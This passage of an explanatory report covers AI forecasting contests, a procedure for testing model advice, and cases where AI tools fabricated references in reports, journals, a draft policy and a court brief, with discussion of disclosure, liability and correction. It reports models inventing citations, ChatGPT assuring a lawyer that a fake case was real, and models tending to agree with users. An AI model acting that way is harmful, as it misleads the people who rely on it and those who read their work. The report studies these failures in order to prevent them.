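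The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams are equal. Judging from that p-value, either team could really be ahead by about six points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but the professionals' lead has shrunk a great deal in little more than a year. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support him.

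Another comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the forecasters had worked largely alone, and that the AI systems might be copying prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections are fair, and the institute had acknowledged that its baseline was old. The objections apply less to the Metaculus contests, which use new forecasts from professionals each season.

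Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions are unlike those that decision-makers bring, and this objection applies to Metaculus too. One difference is that forecasts are unusually easy to score. Each question has an agreed test for the answer and a date by which it will be known. The forecast is a number, the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, and a contest can average scores across a hundred questions.

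A recommendation has few of these advantages. If the council replaces the boiler, it will never learn whether the old one would have lasted the winter. If it waits and the boiler fails, waiting may still have been a sensible decision. Even a perfect forecast of a 15% chance of failure does not settle whether the council's threshold for replacing the boiler should be 10% or 20%.

An office's chat assistant also may not forecast as well as the winning bots. The spring winner ran several kinds of news search and combined many forecasts. None of Metaculus's own simpler bots, each with one fixed prompt, made the top ten that season. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help, because a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points.

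### A procedure for using advice

The council can apply all this in an hour or two. It can skip most of the steps when a decision costs little and is easy to reverse.

1. **State the decision and the options before asking the model.** The options should include waiting and finding out more. Here they are to replace the boiler now, replace it next summer, or pay for an inspection first. The people deciding should also note which option they prefer and why.

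2. **List facts and assumptions separately.** The price of a boiler is a fact that someone can check. The 15% chance of a breakdown is a forecast, and the value of a week's lessons is the council's own judgement. The request should explain how past decisions affected the records, for example that old boilers get extra servicing. It also helps to ask the model what information is missing, because people who ask for advice often leave out something important.

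3. **Test the advice under changed wording.** Someone should repeat the question in new conversations, swap the options, and ask which choice is worse. None of the prompts should reveal which option the council prefers, since models tend to agree with the user. Then they should add realistic details. If the advice changes when the school has a second boiler, the next step is to find out whether it has one. Vardi and Sedoc haven't yet tested whether such checks lead to better decisions, but they do show where to look.

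4. **Seek the strongest contrary case.** In another new conversation, the model can argue for the option it rejected and list what would have to be true for that option to be right. A model can argue fluently for either side, so the quality of the prose counts for nothing. What matters is whether the argument contains a fact or an assumption that the council had missed. Someone who knows the boiler, such as the heating engineer, should also try to find fault with the advice.

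5. **Record the human reason for the choice.** "The model recommended it" is not a reason. A better record would be: "We are replacing the boiler now because the engineer puts the chance of a breakdown at 15%, and we count a closed school as €100,000 of harm on top of the repairs." Anyone who disagrees can then challenge the 15% or the €100,000. If nobody can write such a sentence without mentioning the model, the council isn't ready to decide.

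## Responsibility, disclosure and correction

In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece by its editors about attacks on academic freedom, and several of the references were fake. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the piece after the editors could not explain how the references got in. Readers knew who was responsible because the editors had signed the piece, but without an explanation, nobody could tell which step had failed or whether it had affected other articles.

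### KPMG's case studies

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. Its case studies had 45 citations, and GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that 40 of them had false titles. One case study described a Japanese railway company that used AI agents to suggest trips and predict disruptions, but its source was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Another source, about the telecoms company KPN, described human agents rather than AI agents.

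GPTZero matched 33 of the citations to a likely source. By its count, 12 of these sources supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. The accuracy of the reference was a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. Of the 16 references GPTZero classed as hallucinated, 6 led to a source that supported the claim, while only 1 of the 5 it accepted led to a source that fully supported the claim. Correcting the reference list would have left most of the false claims in place, so someone needed to open each source and compare it with the case study.

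Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper repeated claims from KPMG's AI report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. The errors became public in June 2026, eight months after publication. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) says that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG removed the report and began an investigation. KPMG would probably have found these errors if it had sent each organisation the case study about it before publication.

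### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment, with the Cabinet's approval. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious, as ITWeb (2026) reported. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious.

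Malatsi named the missing step himself in an account reported by Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. A small check would very likely have been enough. If 10% of the references in a long list are false, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Looking up 20 references would have taken less than two hours, at five minutes each, and would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. The department now has to redraft the policy, and the new version may not appear until March 2027.

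Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and TechCentral reported that at least two officials had been suspended. ITWeb reported that Parliament's oversight committee was still dissatisfied with the department's account a month after the withdrawal. A seven-member panel is now reviewing the draft, and its tasks include recommending revisions or removals and replacing the flawed citations (TechCentral, 2026). The panel should be careful when it replaces a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, because finding a real paper that agrees with a sentence doesn't test whether the sentence is true.

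### References that a tool formatted

In September 2025, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain. Its authors used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, which identify articles in a large biomedical database, into formatted references, and didn't check the result. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the references, more than ten in all, cannot be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026, after its editors noticed that they could not verify the references.

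A PubMed ID is a database key, so an ordinary program can look it up and return the right title, authors and year. Copilot probably predicted references that looked right instead of looking them up. The authors needed to use such a program, or at least click on each reference.

Cautious people are prone to overlooking errors that AI tools introduce during formatting, because formatting doesn't feel like asking a model for facts. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of fabricated references in biomedical papers, routinely used AI tools to polish grammar and formatting. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes how a journal asked him about a reference in a paper it was about to publish. A team should therefore compare a draft's names, numbers and references before and after any AI tool edits it, even if the tool was only asked to correct punctuation.

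### Six court decisions that did not exist

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court, citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes.

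Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, and that the lawyers had made things much worse by continuing to defend the decisions after others questioned them. They had not looked up the decisions in a legal database before filing, and they did not admit the error when the airline's lawyers raised it.

### Proven and suspected model errors

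In the cases of the *PNAS* commentary and the New York lawyers, the writers admitted that a model had produced the false references, so the cause is clear. In South Africa, the department confirmed that the sources were fictitious, but the cause is inferred. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes Malatsi as calling unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation".

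The evidence that KPMG's report was wrong is much stronger than the evidence about how KPMG produced it. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) reports that UBS called KPMG's account "factually incorrect", and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* adds that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool because the errors are so consistent, with paraphrased titles throughout and topics listed as authors. That is a reasonable inference, but GPTZero sells the detector it used. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system and the extent of AI involvement "remain unconfirmed".

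In September 2026, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The professor had denied the allegation. A publisher can correct a false statement without knowing who or what produced it, but it needs evidence of the cause before it accuses anyone of misconduct.

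### Who answers for the text

Professional rules in different fields put responsibility on a person or an organisation, never on the model. They differ more in what people have to disclose and check. The table compares some influential examples from law (Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and the English High Court's 2025 ruling in *Ayinde*), scientific publishing (the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the rules of *PNAS*), journalism (the BBC's guidance on AI and the Associated Press's 2023 standards), finance (a 2024 notice to US brokers from their regulator, FINRA) and government (the UK's 2025 *AI Playbook* and its transparency standard for algorithms).

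| Field | Who answers | What they must disclose | What they must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | The lawyer who signs or relies on the document | Depends on the court; some US judges require a statement about AI use | That legal authorities are real and support the argument |
| Journals | The authors, for the whole paper | Use of AI, when they submit the paper | Everything the AI tool produced, including references |
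| Newsrooms | The editors | Use of AI where the audience should know about it | All model output, treated as unvetted source material |
| US brokers | The firm | No general AI notice to clients | That communications are fair, balanced and not misleading |
| UK central government | The department | Public records of tools that strongly influence decisions or deal directly with the public | Human control at the right stages |

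Courts have the most specific requirement, because a lawyer can look up every case and an opponent will probably do so too. The principle of "human control at the right stages" is much vaguer, and a department could follow it sincerely without ever checking a bibliography. ITWeb reported that South Africa's communications department is now enforcing an internal policy on AI use. Such a policy will help only if it specifies the checks, such as looking up every reference before a document goes to the Cabinet.

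Responsibility can extend beyond the person who used the tool. In December 2025 a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because it contained references invented by AI. 李 and 梅 report that the first author was a doctoral student, but the corresponding author, a professor, stepped down as associate dean. A senior person who signs a text therefore has good reason to ask how it was made.

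Publishers do some of the checking even where the rules make authors responsible. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals already check references automatically, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* have tools for this, and the publisher PLOS is exploring options.

### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate duties for transparency and human oversight. The oversight duty, in Article 14, covers "high-risk" systems. These usually include systems that help decide who gets credit, a job or public benefits, but not models that draft economic reports. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

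The transparency duty in Article 50 is more relevant to reports. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

Under the Act's original text, both duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 at the latest for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not propose delaying the duty to disclose published text. An organisation with a high-risk system should look up its current deadline in the amended Act.

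The exception for reviewed text makes sense if someone actually reviews the text, because readers then have a person who vouches for it. But Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and reviewers who only skim a draft miss many errors. A publisher that uses the exception should be able to show what its reviewers checked.

### Whether disclosure helps

Supporters of disclosure argue that readers can't judge a text without knowing how it was made. The South African science academy, ASSAf (2026), responded to the withdrawal of the draft policy by calling for human verification and for transparency about AI-generated content. Disclosure also helps someone who finds an error. An editor at *PNAS* who knew that Copilot had formatted the references would have known to check all of them.

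Critics worry that a notice will replace checking. A notice such as "This report was prepared with the help of AI and may contain errors" applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. It also shifts work to readers, who have less time and fewer documents than the publisher. Tebrake fears that people will ignore chatbot disclaimers when the figures look plausible, and the same concern applies to reports.

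In 13 experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Writers who expect to lose trust have a reason not to disclose, so a voluntary disclosure rule may show which writers are honest rather than which are careless.

The objections, though strong against a general notice, are weak against a specific one. For example, a report on Italy's economy could include this note: "A language model drafted sections 2 and 3 from the Istat releases listed below. An economist compared every figure with those releases on 2 December 2026. Nobody checked the background section against its sources." The last sentence is the most useful to readers, and having to publish it might embarrass the team into checking the background section. If a writer used a model only to correct spelling, the team could record this internally instead of publishing it,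 provided someone compared the text before and after the corrections.

### Whether developers should share the liability

The publisher of a report can choose the model, check the draft and decide not to publish, so it makes sense for the publisher to be responsible to readers for errors. It is harder to decide whether the publisher should be able to recover some of the cost of an error from the model's developer, and whether people harmed by the error should be able to sue the developer directly.

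In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an early American case over ChatGPT's output. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but didn't believe it or publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and partly because Walters had suffered no damage. The result might have been different if a newspaper had printed the claim, and a trial court's ruling in one state doesn't settle the law elsewhere.

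A new EU directive treats software as a product, which makes it easier to claim compensation for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company that lost money because of a false growth figure couldn't claim under it. The directive's preamble also says that information itself is not a product. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

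The main argument for developer liability is that a developer can reduce an error for millions of users at once. If Copilot's developer made it look up PubMed IDs, this would prevent the *PNAS* error for every user, whereas each author can only prevent their own. Liability would also counter the incentive to release models that guess. But the developer doesn't know whether an answer will end up in a private note or a budget, and a developer that had to pay for every false sentence might make its model decline to answer far too often. Users might also check less if someone else paid for their mistakes.

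A reasonable division would leave the publisher responsible to its readers and make the developer share the cost in two situations. The first is when the product fails at something the developer specifically promised, such as "every citation verified". The second is when the developer knows its model keeps repeating a harmful falsehood about someone and does little to stop it. The person harmed by the falsehood may never have used the model, and so had no chance to read a warning or check the answer.

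### The minimum record

Authors who keep a short record for each report could answer the question that the education journal's editors couldn't. The second column shows what a team might write for one sentence about Italy's growth in 2024.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Exact model name, high effort, search on, 1 December 2026 |
| Sources | Istat, release of 22 September 2026, with a saved copy |
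| Prompts and queries | Annual change in GDP volume, Italy, 2024; result 1.1% |
| Checks and results | Program matched 1.1% to the release; the earlier figure of 0.7% failed |
| Reviewer | Name, date and the claims they compared with the source |
| Changes | "From 0.7%" corrected to "from 0.8%", with the reason |

The team should save the model's output as well as the prompt, because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. It should also save a copy of each source, since web pages change. Most of this can be automated, but the reviewer must write their own entry, which should list what they compared instead of just "approved".

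The AI Act requires organisations to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, which is too short for a report. The problems in KPMG's report came to light after eight months, and people may cite a report for years, so the team should keep the record for as long as the report remains in use. If the prompts contain confidential material, the team can restrict access to the record.

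### Correcting the copies too

Most known fabricated references stay uncorrected. When Topaz's team published its audit in May 2026, journals had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in which the team had found fabricated references.

Retraction Watch reported that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of *JAMA* journals, argue that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors take responsibility for all of it. Topaz's team recommends a correction or retraction when the false references affect the conclusions. The stricter rule would give authors a strong reason to check, but it would also remove sound findings over one bad reference. For a report, a better test is whether the team can vouch for the rest within a day or two. If it can, it can correct the error, but if it can't, as in South Africa, it should withdraw the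 whole document.

Publishers can withdraw faulty work quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 preprints on 6 October 2026 describing an internal model's results on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three within a day because of errors. It withdrew only those three, so the other 719 remained available.

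A correction also has to reach people who have already used the false statement. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Put a notice on the report as soon as someone confirms the error, at the same web address. If the report simply disappears, a reader who follows an old link won't learn what was wrong with it.
2. Use the record to find other claims that came from the same source, query or editing step. If a tool invented one reference, the team should check every reference that it touched.
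3. Publish the false statement, the correct one, the date and the effect on the conclusions. For example: "We wrote that Istat had raised growth from 0.7%. The earlier estimate was 0.8%. Our conclusions do not change." If a figure was right when the team published it and Istat has since revised it, the notice should call this an update.
4. Write to everyone who received the report, and search for its title and most distinctive figures to find others who repeated them. In KPMG's case, that would include the trade publications and the Czech newspaper.
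5. Write to the people and organisations the error misrepresented. Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to send his ruling to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did something similar voluntarily, by writing to six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited, as Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes.
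6. Ask the main chatbots about the claim, and report any that still repeat it to their developers. A chatbot that searches the web may find the notice, but a model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it. The team should ask again a month later.
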